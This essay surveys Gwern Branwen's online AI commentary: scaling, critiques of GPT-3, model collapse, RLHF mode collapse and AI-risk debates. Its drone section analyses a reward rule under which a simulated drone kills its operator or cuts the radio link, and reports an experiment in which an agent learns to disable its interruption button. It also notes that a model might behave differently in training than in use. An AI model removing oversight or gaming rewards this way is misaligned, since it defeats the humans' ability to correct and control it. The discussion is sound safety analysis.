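# Gwern Branwen's AI commentary on Hacker News, Reddit and Twitter

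## Who Gwern is and where the comments appeared

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American writer best known for arguing, earlier than most, that neural networks become more capable as they get larger. *About Gwern* gives the occupation "freelance American writer & researcher" and reports more than 90,000 edits to Wikipedia and related projects since 2004. Gwern publishes essays on a personal website, Gwern.net, about subjects including statistics, psychology, darknet markets, anime and AI. Its home page lists AI scaling first among the subjects Gwern is known for. Gwern has also spent years replying to other people's comments about AI on Hacker News, Reddit and Twitter (X since 2023).

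In August 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Gwern Branwen in person for several hours. Gwern agreed only to a text transcript, so Patel re-enacted the conversation for video with a friend, Chris Painter, speaking Gwern's words. When asked in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* what people underrate about anonymity, Gwern said that strangers cannot stereotype a pseudonymous writer in advance and have to read at least a little before dismissing anything. This advantage probably matters more in a comment thread than on a personal website, since most people in a thread see only a username and a paragraph.

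### The scaling hypothesis

In most of the AI comments, Gwern defends the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that neural networks of known design gain new abilities when they get more computation, data and parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both learned by predicting the next piece of text in material from the internet. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, making it 117 times as large as GPT-2. It could do sums when its prompt included a few worked examples, although nobody had programmed it to add or trained it specifically for arithmetic.

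In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern suggested why size might have this effect. A network can store tens of thousands of ready-made sums in the space that a general rule for addition would take up, so early in training, or with little data, it memorises them. Text on the scale of the internet contains far more sums than a network can store. Past some point the memorised table takes up more room than the rule, and the simplest way left to predict the text is to add. Gwern applied the same reasoning to learning itself, arguing that a network that meets enough slightly different tasks ends up with a general method for learning new ones. This was conjecture, but the observation behind it was firmer, because GPT-3's prediction error had fallen roughly along the curve that OpenAI's researchers had drawn from much smaller models.

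A stronger form of the hypothesis is that intelligence is nothing more than simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. One can accept the measured curves without accepting this claim.

In the mid-2000s, Gwern read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that the right algorithms would turn up once computing power was cheap enough. Gwern thought this was magical thinking. Years of reading papers changed Gwern's mind, as the datasets, the models and the number of processors kept growing and the uses kept widening. GPT-3 was the crucial test, because dull results from so large a jump in size would have counted heavily against the view. Its results still surprised Gwern, who had suspected that gains from increasing size were already tapering off and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further.

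The essay, which is the best-known statement of Gwern's position, grew out of the same kind of quarrel as the comments. After finishing reading the GPT-3 paper, Gwern looked at Twitter and found people dismissing the model because it did not set records on standard tests. "Someone was wrong on the Internet," Gwern told Patel.

### Three places to argue

Gwern uses the name "gwern" on all three sites, but they suit different kinds of argument.

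Hacker News is a single stream of links run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Many of its readers are programmers and company founders. Each link has a discussion thread, with replies indented beneath the comments they answer. Comments can run to many paragraphs. Readers vote on them, but only a comment's author can see its score, so someone who opens an old thread can read the whole exchange but has little indication of how many people read it or agreed.

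Reddit is divided into subject forums, called subreddits, each with its own moderators and rules. Threads nest in much the same way, and vote totals are usually public. Two subreddits are directly connected with Gwern. r/MLScaling covers research on scaling. Gwern lists it under 30 October 2020 in *Blog Posts*, an index of short writings, and refers readers to it in the scaling essay for more. r/gwern carries news of the website. In September 2021 Gwern tweeted a link to a post there about the return of an earlier feature for browsing a page's references.

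Twitter gives writers the least space of the three sites. An ordinary tweet is limited to 280 characters, so a long argument has to be split across several. Gwern's tweets are full of shorthand, such as "OA" for OpenAI, "DM" for DeepMind and "NN" for neural network. Replies appear beneath the tweet they answer, where few people see them without opening the conversation. Gwern came to Twitter late and somewhat reluctantly, recalling in November 2022 that he had taken it up only after Google+, the social network that Google closed to the public in 2019. He called the change "a definite downgrade".

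That same month Gwern described the tweets as "drafts/notes", and at least one does seem to have been a draft for a later piece. In September 2021 Gwern tweeted that a minivan goes faster than anything a medieval peasant would ever have seen move, then added speed estimates for cliff divers, horses and skiers. A short piece titled "Peak Pre-Modern Human Speed" appears in the index under January 2022. Much of the AI commentary should probably also be read as unfinished thinking that Gwern might revise or drop.

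Gwern also wrote for AIs. In December 2023 Gwern apologised to anyone tired of the long replies, explaining that "I was simply talking to myself, and the AIs." Language models train on text from the internet, and in the introduction to the Patel interview Gwern describes writing as a way to influence future models. On that view, a reply may be worth writing even if hardly anyone reads it.

### What survives of the tweets

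Old comments on Hacker News and Reddit generally stay in their threads, where anyone can read them in context. Tweets are harder to follow years later. The best source for Gwern's tweets is the set of copies Gwern saved on Gwern.net of the private statistics pages that Twitter offered its users. These copies include months from August 2020 to April 2024 and give the text of each listed tweet, usually with the number of times Twitter displayed it.

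The *Blog Posts* index is a partial supplement. It runs from 2011 to 2026 and includes short pieces that Gwern first posted elsewhere. It has only two entries for 2020 and 25 for 2024, and few for most of the years in which the Twitter files matter most.

The Twitter files have several gaps. The most serious is that the tweet Gwern was answering is usually missing. One entry from June 2023 reads, in full, "More for you. I mean, it *was* good kimchi, right?" Technical replies lose their context too, and a flat "Yes, they do" may come from a dispute whose other side is missing. In such cases, the only surviving version of an opponent's claim is often Gwern's, written in the middle of the argument.

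Entries have a month and day but no year, so readers have to infer the year from the date in the file's name. For example, tweets marked November in a file dated 13 February 2023 are from November 2022. Several of them discuss the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that month, which supports the date.

Some files are also much fuller than others. Gwern saved the four weeks to 10 June 2023 in two versions, a short one with a dozen tweets and a longer one that includes replies and has more than a hundred. Where only the short version survives, as for August 2020, most of the replies are probably missing, so a subject's absence from the file doesn't show that Gwern never discussed it that month.

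### Reading the numbers

Twitter reports two counts for each tweet. Impressions are the number of times Twitter displayed it. Engagements include clicks to see the details, likes, retweets and visits to the author's profile, according to the blog Cyborgology. The engagement rate is engagements divided by impressions.

On 6 August 2020, Gwern asked on Twitter for examples of tasks at which AI had matched the best humans and then stalled. The tweet has 54,656 impressions and 3,457 engagements, an engagement rate of 6.3%. Fewer than 54,656 people may have read it, since one person can account for several impressions and scrolling past a tweet counts as an impression.

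The engagement rate means very little for tweets with few impressions. The newest entry in the fuller June 2023 file was an hour old when Gwern saved the file, and had 11 impressions, 5 engagements and a rate of 45.5%. Counts also keep rising for weeks. One tweet of 30 April 2024 had 4,305 impressions when Gwern (2024) saved the page on 15 May and 4,620 on 8 June, a rise of 7%. Such a rise hardly matters for tweets a few weeks old, but the counts for tweets from the last day or two before a file's date are close to useless.

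Gwern's tweets had about 1.0 million impressions in August 2020, or 32,400 a day (Gwern 2020, *Tweet activity*). Over the 28 days to 10 June 2023 they had 155,000, or 5,600 a day, roughly a sixth of the earlier rate (Gwern 2023, *Tweet activity*). This may be partly because August 2020 fell in the first excitement over GPT-3, when Gwern's samples of its writing were the most visited page on the site.

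A change in who could see the tweets may explain another part of the drop in impressions. Other users retweeted Gwern without comment 253 times in August 2020, 63 times in December 2020 and once in September 2021. No saved month after that has more than one such retweet, although likes were still running at about a thousand a month in mid-2023. Twitter does not allow retweets from protected accounts, which only approved followers can read. A switch to protected status would explain the missing retweets and some of the lost impressions, though a fault in Twitter's counter could also explain the missing retweets. Link clicks fell from 140 a day in August 2020 to 28 a day in the weeks to 10 June 2023, but were back up to 130 a day in September 2023, so the remaining readers were still interested.

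Gwern's technical replies on Twitter reached few people. Impression counts survive for a dozen tweets Gwern posted on 1 June 2023, nearly all about how AI systems learn from rewards and what can go wrong. Ten of them had between 39 and 147 impressions when Gwern saved the page nine days later. The highest count in the same file, 13,001, was for a notice of travel plans, so impressions are a poor guide to how substantive a comment was.

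### Visits to Gwern.net

Gwern also kept a half-yearly log, *Gwern.net Website Traffic*, of where the website's visitors came from. From 2 January to 1 July 2023, Twitter sent 23,445 visits, Hacker News 20,888, Reddit 6,254 and LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, 3,389. The order was quite different in earlier years.

| Period | Hacker News | Reddit | Twitter | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
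| January–July 2016 | 2,518 | 17,792 | 2,572 | 2,135 |
| July 2016–January 2017 | 42,341 | 16,151 | 4,915 | not in top ten |
| July 2020–January 2021 | 12,258 | 10,262 | 27,904 | 3,176 |
| July 2022–January 2023 | 17,177 | 12,096 | 10,787 | 1,951 |
| January–July 2023 | 20,888 | 6,254 | 23,445 | 3,389 |

The log counts clicks on anyone's link to the site, so these visits should not be credited to Gwern's own comments. Hacker News sent about seventeen times as many visitors in the second half of 2016 as in the first, and Gwern attributed the later figure mainly to a few big submissions by other people. The log also misses anyone who is convinced by a comment on Reddit but doesn't click through to the site. Some readers clearly valued the comments in their own right. Alexey Guzey's selection, *Gwern's Most Important Writing (in essays, tweets, book reviews, and other forms)*, contains four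 essays, five tweets and a Reddit comment.

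## Defending scaling against sceptics, up to 2022

In the summer of 2020, some critics held that GPT-3 only repeated text it had memorised. On 18 June Gwern (2020) tweeted several samples from the model. One, which took a good hour of probing to get, came with the taunt "Tell me again how this is 'just memorization'". Others were Tom Swifties, sentences that pun on what Tom says and how he says it. Gwern gave GPT-3 some examples by the blogger Scott Alexander and counted two successes in 22 attempts. One success was "'She was kind of cute before all that plastic surgery', Tom said cosmetically." Apart from the scaling essay, the evidence for Gwern's side of the argument in these years comes mostly from tweets like these, one long Reddit post and a few short pieces on Gwern.net, not from Hacker News threads.

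GPT-3 can't have memorised a joke that appears nowhere in its training text, but Gwern didn't show that these two were new, and one hit in eleven is weak evidence that it has a feel for puns. Gwern partly conceded this at the time, writing of GPT-3 and puns that "I'm not sure it really gets them". In December 2020 Gwern tweeted that when somebody says X is "just" Y, we learn more about Y than about X. The tweet doesn't mention AI, but by the same reasoning, if a program that makes up puns is just memorising, then memorisation can do more than critics supposed.

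### What a wrong answer shows

On 17 July, Gwern (2020) gave GPT-3 users a useful rule for testing the model: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. Gwern wrote that nearly every time GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings eventually worked. Twitter displayed the tweet 99,870 times.

The settings matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks among them. The temperature setting controls how often the software strays from the most likely choice. Another setting has the model write several answers and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability. On 5 August Gwern advised someone whose tests had failed to try a temperature of 1 and the best of 20 answers. He said the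 usual choice, a temperature of 0.7 and a single answer, was arbitrary and would miss better answers to "tricky questions involving thinking".

On 22 August Gwern asked another tester, who isn't named in the saved tweet, whether the published questions were all the questions, and why the tester hadn't reused the ones put to GPT-2 in January. This was a good challenge, because repeating the same questions measures progress, while a new list of failures shows only that some questions are still too hard.

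Under this rule, though, no sceptic can ever produce evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a failure can always be the tester's fault. And the person who did the hour of probing knew what a good answer looked like.

### nostalgebraist's objection

The best contemporary criticism took up exactly this problem. Its author was nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had called the GPT-3 paper "disappointing" in 2020. The following year nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, set out the argument of the scaling enthusiasts, naming Gwern as one source of it, in four steps:

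1. More compute and data will keep reducing a model's prediction error, without any new ideas.
2. The error might go on falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities, because text includes advanced textbooks, debates between economists and translations between any two languages.
4. The error falls fast enough, for a feasible increase in size, to make models noticeably more intelligent.

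nostalgebraist accepted the first three and disputed the fourth. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, somebody will pay for it. If it takes a one followed by a hundred zeros, nobody ever will. It could also be that the abilities people care about only appear in the last tiny sliver of error.

Gwern had much the same doubt until GPT-3 appeared, and nostalgebraist quoted a passage from him admitting it. So the fourth step rested largely on one observation, that GPT-3 was more intelligent than GPT-2, and the evidence for this came mostly from prompting.

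Gwern and nostalgebraist agreed that prompting understates what a model knows. GPT-3 learned to continue text as its writer would have, mistakes included, so a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt looked like the work of someone who would get it wrong. But nostalgebraist pointed out that test scores can also mislead in the other direction. Larger models get better at guessing which task a prompt is meant to set, as well as at doing the task, and a test score combines the two. Some of what looked like growing intelligence may therefore have been better guessing. When a person searches for a prompt that works, the score also depends on that person's skill.

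The remedy was to train a model briefly on the task itself, so that it would use whatever relevant ability it had. Researchers already did this with BERT, an older Google model. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, BERT-Large with such training did about as well as GPT-3 did from a prompt containing worked examples, although GPT-3 was 500 times larger. Either prompts failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability, or most of its extra size had added very little. nostalgebraist wrote in July 2021 that nobody knew which, but corrected this in November, because a method published that March had brought GPT models level with BERTs of similar size. nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, however. Another writer, janus, who claimed to be one of the enthusiasts, commented that nostalgebraist's essay was the best post about language models in a long time.

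nostalgebraist also made predictions. Larger models would automate routine work with language and be "highly impactful, but banal". They wouldn't be intelligent in any way that GPT-2 was not, and they would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. The first part has held up well. The rest was wrong, since by late 2026 systems built on language models prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

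It's less clear that this vindicates the fourth step as the essay stated it. That step is about what happens when prediction error falls, but other methods have also contributed a good deal to the systems of 2026. Developers now train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to a wanted result, and have them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gwern was right about where the models were heading, but nobody has tested how far size alone would have taken them.

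### Does progress stop at the human level?

On 6 August 2020, Gwern asked about tasks at which AI had matched the best humans and then stalled, even though research had continued and there was room to improve. There should be many such tasks if human performance is a natural barrier, but few if it is just another point on AI's improvement curve. In the latter case, AI may soon go from equalling the best people to far exceeding them.

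Gwern sorted some examples in a second tweet. Computers had far surpassed people in arithmetic, chess and Go. Noughts and crosses didn't count because perfect play is easy to reach and can't be surpassed. In the board game Arimaa and the video games StarCraft and Dota 2, AI had reached human level but perhaps not passed it, which Gwern attributed to researchers losing interest. Gwern's saved copy doesn't include other people's answers.

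The claim depends heavily on its conditions. Researchers often drop a game once a program has beaten the champions, so requiring continued research excludes many cases that might have shown a plateau. The clear examples are also tasks in which a computer can check whether it has won. One would most expect progress to flatten out near the human level in language models, because they learn from human writing. Mathematics now strongly supports Gwern's view, but a computer can check a proof too. The question is harder to settle for work that only a person can judge, such as an essay.

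Two tweets from 2022 apply similar reasoning to forecast dates. In July Gwern (2022) remarked that there were only so many ways to extrapolate computing power or estimate how much the brain has. He said that anyone who did so would land between 2020 and 2050, unless they agreed with the physicist Roger Penrose that a computer could not do what a mind does. Such forecasts therefore resemble each other, but their agreement is weak evidence because the forecasters were all doing nearly the same calculation.

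On 30 November Gwern recalled a 2016 survey in which AI experts expected it to take until 2050 for a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Their forecast was more than two decades too late. Gwern added only a thinking-face emoji.

### Labels and letters

Sceptics also argued that AI depended on large numbers of people labelling data by hand. In August 2021 Gwern called one such comment "painfully out of date" and asked which of the past year's successes had needed perfect labels. GPT-3 hadn't, because it learned to predict text and the correct answers were already in the text. Human labelling did return soon afterwards, when companies began training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but the underlying models had already learned most of what they knew without those ratings.

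Gwern attributed other failures to how a model receives text. Software first cuts the text into chunks, often whole words, and GPT-3 receives a number for each chunk instead of its letters. It has to work out spelling and sound from indirect clues, which would explain why it was bad at rhymes and anagrams. On this account, such failures are weak evidence of limits to scaling.

In late November 2022, users reported that newer versions of GPT-3 could rhyme. Gwern was doubtful at first because the rhymes "all looked common & memorized", an objection Gwern had mocked two years before. Gwern then guessed that OpenAI had changed how it split up text, and predicted that arithmetic and the shuffling of letters should therefore improve faster than rhyme, since a model has much more to learn about sound. But Jan Leike of OpenAI seemed to think that the way text was split had not changed, and that the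 company's training on human feedback was somehow helping. The explanation had led Gwern to a clear prediction about OpenAI's methods that was apparently wrong, and Gwern wrote, "I'm confused."

Gwern had suspected the same cause when OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 produced garbled lettering. In *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, which began as a comment under the LessWrong post *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, Gwern (2022) judged that known techniques could fix the lettering and the model's other main faults. By mid-2026 several image generators could produce large amounts of accurate text. In *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*, another comment under the same LessWrong post, Gwern (2022) answered the title's question only with "maybe".

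### Training on AI output

As generated text and images spread, people began to worry that later models would learn from the output of earlier ones, copy their mistakes and get steadily worse, a decline now known as model collapse. In September 2021 Gwern suggested to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that text and image generators should put a watermark at the start of each output. Later models would then learn AI output as one genre among many, rather than learning an older model's quirks as facts about the world.

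*Model Collapse Won’t Happen* (Gwern, May 2022) expanded this into four arguments. First, models already learn from online photographs that have been repeatedly edited and compressed. Second, existing collections are large enough, because more efficient future models could learn more from the same images, and art sites still held hundreds of millions of unused ones. Third, people share good pictures and mock bad ones, which teaches later models the difference. Fourth, random mistakes tend to cancel out, and if a mistake is consistent enough for critics to notice, such as DALL·E 2's melted hands, a model can learn it as a style that users could request.

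The argument about style is the cleverest and probably the weakest. It works for mistakes that are visible in a picture, but less well for omissions, such as rare subjects that each generation of models draws a little less often, because no single picture shows that they are missing.

The argument about existing data has held up better. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) points out that early studies of model collapse mostly assumed that each new generation's output replaced the older data. It examines what happens when real and generated data accumulate together, and presents this as a way to avoid collapse. Models have also kept improving although the web now contains a great deal of AI writing, so the general decline that critics predicted hasn't happened. This doesn't show that generated data is harmless, since developers choose their training data carefully.

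Gwern's own worry in the piece was that once anyone can produce excellent work in a new style, audiences may never stay with one style long enough for it to develop.

### Forecasts for 2023 and 2024

For the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, in May 2022, Gwern (2022) listed forecasts for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Gwern first posted the list on r/MLScaling, where an outside reader reviewed it in October 2024. Most of the verdicts given here are Gwern's own, added later. Gwern predicted that neural networks would overtake older methods on data in tables ("largely true") and that someone would get round to generating music, as the start-ups Suno and Udio did. Gwern also predicted that very large image models would become resistant to pictures designed to fool them, which remained unproven in 2025, and thought that automated theorem proving might be close to a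 sudden jump, which now looks like the best forecast on the list. The forecast of no major progress in self-driving cars has no verdict, but it looks wrong, because Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by the end of 2024. Gwern gave no probabilities, so the list is hard to score as a whole.

Gwern thought the post's most important miss was its prediction that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models, and would instead use them out of sight for jobs like ranking search results. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its popularity panicked those companies into releasing their own chatbots. Gwern wrote afterwards that nobody, even inside OpenAI, had foreseen how popular a somewhat better model with a more convenient web page would be.

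## Chatbot training, secret research and AI risk in 2023

Most people who first tried a language model in 2023 used one that OpenAI had trained in two stages. The model first learned to predict text, as GPT-3 had, and then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that this network scores highly. On 11 April Gwern called the method "greatly overrated", saying it mostly exploited abilities the model already had and caused as many problems as it solved.

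### Mode collapse

Gwern complained most about mode collapse, in which a model that could once produce many different outputs narrows to a few stock ones. Gwern's usual example was poetry. In November 2022 Gwern was confused to see GPT-3 suddenly rhyming, but by February 2023 had decided that ChatGPT was still relying on memorised rhymes, which had "fooled me a bit".

The rhyming was also hard to turn off. In a Twitter thread of 16 March that Gwern Branwen archived, Jeff Ladish reported that GPT-4 kept rhyming after he told it not to, and gave bizarre justifications when he asked it to show its work. Gwern blamed RLHF combined with the fact that the model, like GPT-3, doesn't receive individual letters, which makes it bad at identifying rhymes. If raters reward rhyming verse, training pushes the model towards pairs of words it has memorised, and it can't reliably detect when it has stopped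 rhyming. In April Gwern compared asking ChatGPT for an unrhymed poem to asking a person for a poem that avoids a nonsense word. But someone told Ladish that asking for "free verse" seemed to work. If so, the model could still write unrhymed poems and the problem was the prompt, as Gwern had often told GPT-3's critics.

On 8 June Gwern cited a study of jokes as "More RLHF mode collapse". In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT about a thousand times for a joke, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation for each request. Of the 1,008 jokes they got, more than 90% were the same 25, and the four most common made up half. The most frequent, which appeared 140 times, was about the scarecrow who got an award for being outstanding in his field. All 25 were existing jokes that can be found with an ordinary web search.

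This is strong evidence that ChatGPT had a small repertoire but weak evidence about the cause, because Jentzsch and Kersting had no model without RLHF to compare it with. Gwern complained that they should have tested several versions. He said an older GPT-3 model had also memorised most of its good jokes without narrowing to a handful, but he gave no counts. The requests were also minimal. When the researchers named a subject, such as machine learning, ChatGPT did produce new jokes, though mostly poor ones.

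A LessWrong post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared model versions and argued against blaming RLHF for the collapse. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated samples, showed mode collapse, but its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not. One reply objected that everyone who generates more than a few poems notices how narrow ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 are. The reply is probably Gwern's, since it describes an evening spent on the kind of Japanese verse Gwern was tweeting about that March.

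The post and the reply also both cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Before RLHF, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to test questions matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched much less well. A model that puts too much probability on its top answer will tend to repeat itself, so this supports Gwern, although the evidence comes from test questions rather than poems. However, Anthropic's Claude went through a variant of RLHF and users still found its poetry varied, so the fault may have been in how OpenAI applied the method.

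Gwern sometimes overstated the damage. In June he wrote that RLHF "destroys GPT-4 output", and that GPT-4's fiction had improved far less than its code. But in April he had asked GPT-4 to rewrite *Paradise Lost* in alliterative verse, correcting itself line by line, and thought the result was the first version he would like to read in full. Gwern noted in March that OpenAI offered no GPT-4 without RLHF, so nobody outside the company could measure the damage directly. It was also easy to blame mode collapse for any repetition. In February Gwern suggested it as the reason Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, kept giving the same wrong date, but by mid-March he thought Bing's model had never gone through RLHF.

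*Generative AI mode collapse*, a later page on Gwern.net, attributes the loss of variety to both RLHF and instruction-tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. This explanation fits text-davinci-002 better than RLHF alone does. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern argues that writers mistake the blandness of chatbots for the limit of what language models can write. The evidence supports at least the claim that a chatbot's default style is a poor test of the underlying model.

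### Reading silence

Outsiders also had to guess what the laboratories were working on. In January Gwern wrote that one can often tell when people have joined Google, the National Security Agency or a secretive trading firm, because their blogs and papers "abruptly slow to a trickle". He applied the same reasoning to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. On 26 March 2023 Gwern tweeted that he woke up "slightly more concerned" each day, because more than a year had passed since Gato and few DeepMind papers had appeared recently. Someone pointed out that Gato was only ten months old. Gwern checked the date, agreed, and said this made him "15% less anxious".

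By 29 May Gwern had more reasons to think that DeepMind had unpublished results. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the company was scaling Gato up, yet no follow-up papers had appeared. "They must have *something*, but what?" Gwern wrote. As a precedent, Gwern cited several forecasts about AI and the video game StarCraft, which had seemed to fail until it emerged that DeepMind had already built AlphaStar, a program that played the game at a professional level.

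AlphaStar shows that a laboratory can hide a major result for a while, but not how often a silent laboratory is doing so. People remember secret projects that came to light more than quiet ones that went nowhere. Suppose the chance of a year without papers is 90% if DeepMind is hiding a strong successor and 60% if it has dropped the project or moved the staff. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance of a hidden successor at only 60%. Gwern himself mentioned a rival explanation, that Google had just merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, to work on a model called Gemini. In February, he had been less willing to infer hidden work and rejected secrecy as an explanation for the lack of strong Chinese chatbots.

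The inference was partly right. On 20 June DeepMind announced RoboCat, a Gato-based system for controlling robot arms, so there had been unpublished work. But RoboCat was much narrower than the giant general-purpose agent Gwern feared, and Google put its main effort into Gemini.

In March Gwern made a more useful version of the argument, based on ordinary delay. He suggested assuming that a free service with no login is at least two years behind the best systems, a paid one a year behind and a newly published paper six months behind. He was answering people who thought AI couldn't draw hands because the free image generators couldn't. The figures were guesses, but people can follow the advice without knowing what a particular laboratory is hiding.

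### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. According to Hamilton, the drone learned that the operator's refusals kept it from earning points, and killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

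When the story spread at the start of June, the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Gwern found this "very confusing", since Hamilton had repeatedly talked about training the system. The next day Gwern complained that saying "taken out of context" is no explanation unless somebody supplies the context.

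Gwern thought that a real simulation could easily go the same way. He proposed a rule that gives one point for each missile site destroyed, unless the operator has marked it as off limits. If there are ten sites and the operator would forbid four, a drone that obeys earns six points. A drone that kills the operator first earns ten, minus any penalty for the killing, so a penalty of less than four points won't deter it. A larger penalty protects the operator, but the drone can still keep all ten sites unmarked by cutting the radio link. This can happen without anyone rewarding attacks on operators. Rewards also go wrong by accident. In March, Gwern had recalled that a sign error once led OpenAI to train a model to be as obscene as possible.

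Gwern's example works only if the drone can earn points when no order arrives. If the rule gave points only for sites the operator had approved, killing the operator would earn nothing. The simulation also has to let the drone attack its own side, and the drone has to try this often enough in training to learn that it raises its score. Gwern showed that a natural-looking rule could produce the behaviour, but not that the Air Force's rules would.

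For evidence, Gwern cited DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) as showing that the learning algorithm A2C, but not DQN, "kills the human". Nobody dies in the experiment, which placed a simulated agent in a small grid and gave it 50 points for reaching a goal, minus one for each step. The direct route crossed a tile that, half the time, froze the agent until the episode ended, while it kept losing points. A detour led past a button that switched the interruption off. The researchers wanted an agent that would ignore the button.

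A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, avoided pressing it only after the researchers made a small change to their code. When an interruption overrode Rainbow's move, they had it learn from the move it was forced to make instead of the one it had chosen, so it never learned that trying to walk on sometimes fails. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same off-switch problem for agents built on language models.

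So Gwern was right about the algorithms, but the experiment is a poor match for the drone. According to him, earlier F-16 simulations had used soft actor-critic, which he predicted would behave like A2C. Leike and colleagues attribute Rainbow's indifference to its being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best course of action from moves it wouldn't itself have chosen. Soft actor-critic is also off-policy, which counts against Gwern's prediction.

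But the distinction may not matter for the drone. Under Gwern's rule, the operator lowers the drone's score and never overrides its moves, so any algorithm that maximises the score has a reason to remove the operator. In a more similar test from the same paper, a supervisor was present half the time and punished the agent for taking a shortcut. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

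### Live internet access

On 1 June Gwern also predicted that developers would take more risks with their models' internet access. He recalled that two years earlier everyone had said giving a language model live access would be crazy, and several companies had since done it. He therefore told people not to expect "of course they won't be given live access during RL" (reinforcement learning) to last. Live access at that stage is riskier than letting a finished model look things up, because the model may try many different actions on real websites while it learns.

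The obvious alternative is to train on a saved copy of the web. Gwern argued about this on 9 and 10 June with someone whose comments are missing. He pointed out that a saved copy of Twitter would have recommendations that never changed and no news from after the date of the copy. A model could detect this and might then behave differently in training than in use. If Twitter were left out altogether, the model would get no training on a site that people will want it to use.

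Gwern set no date and didn't say how many developers would have to give in, so the forecast is hard to score. The precedent behind it was also about finished models, and a developer who accepts the risk from a finished model might still refuse the larger risk during training.

### The pause

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some critics objected that chips would pile up during the pause, creating a "hardware overhang" of spare computing power that would let developers make a sudden jump afterwards. On 29 March Gwern replied, "You mean the hardware overhang that *already* exists?"

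Two weeks earlier he had called the overhang the most frightening part of neural networks since 2011. Training a network takes far more computing power than running it once, so whoever has the machines to train a powerful model can immediately run a great many copies. That danger exists with or without a pause. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since a pause could still make the overhang larger, but six months of extra chips is a modest addition.

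Gwern favoured stronger measures than the letter did. He argued that governments should regulate chip factories, because there are few of them and control is harder at every later point. To the argument that delay would kill people by postponing AI's medical benefits, he replied that a delay of ten or twenty years "only kills about an eighth" of the population. That figure is about right, since some 60 million people die each year, which adds up to an eighth of eight billion in around 17 years. But most of those people would die anyway unless AI both arrived sooner and ended most causes of death. In April he was scornful that OpenAI wouldn't agree to pause training a system it claimed not to be training.

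Gwern's most widely seen tweet on AI risk that January, with 14,917 impressions, was a reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. Chollet had apparently demanded to know exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe. Gwern answered that anyone who had applied this test to nuclear bombs would have dismissed them until 1939, a year before researchers stopped publishing. Others objected that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction years earlier. Gwern replied that Szilard's patent was secret, so a sceptic still wouldn't have had a public explanation.

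This is a good argument against waiting for a detailed mechanism before taking a danger seriously. It isn't evidence that the danger is real, since many vaguely described dangers never materialize. Gwern used the same history in May to argue that there had been "zero chance" of Hitler or Stalin getting a bomb in the Second World War, so people at the time could also be far too alarmed.

Arguments about AI were getting more hostile, and Gwern suspected this was because power and money were now at stake. On 19 March he reported that new moderators had banned him from two AI subreddits after more than three years of contributions. As he remembered it, he had broken new rules about politics by posting a news article about ChatGPT causing a row in India and an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier on Chinese investment in AI hacking. He didn't name the subreddits, and the moderators' side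 is missing.

### LeCun and Shalizi

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that systems like ChatGPT could never be reliable because they write one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the system can't recover, a 500-piece answer has less than a 1% chance of staying correct.

Gwern attacked the assumption behind LeCun's calculation, which is that a model never corrects its mistakes. Models can write a wrong step and then correct it, and they were already doing so when prompts asked them to reason aloud. Gwern added that if a model corrects errors faster than it makes them, the number of remaining errors should fall as the answer gets longer. Later models have borne him out, since they routinely get better answers by working through long chains of reasoning.

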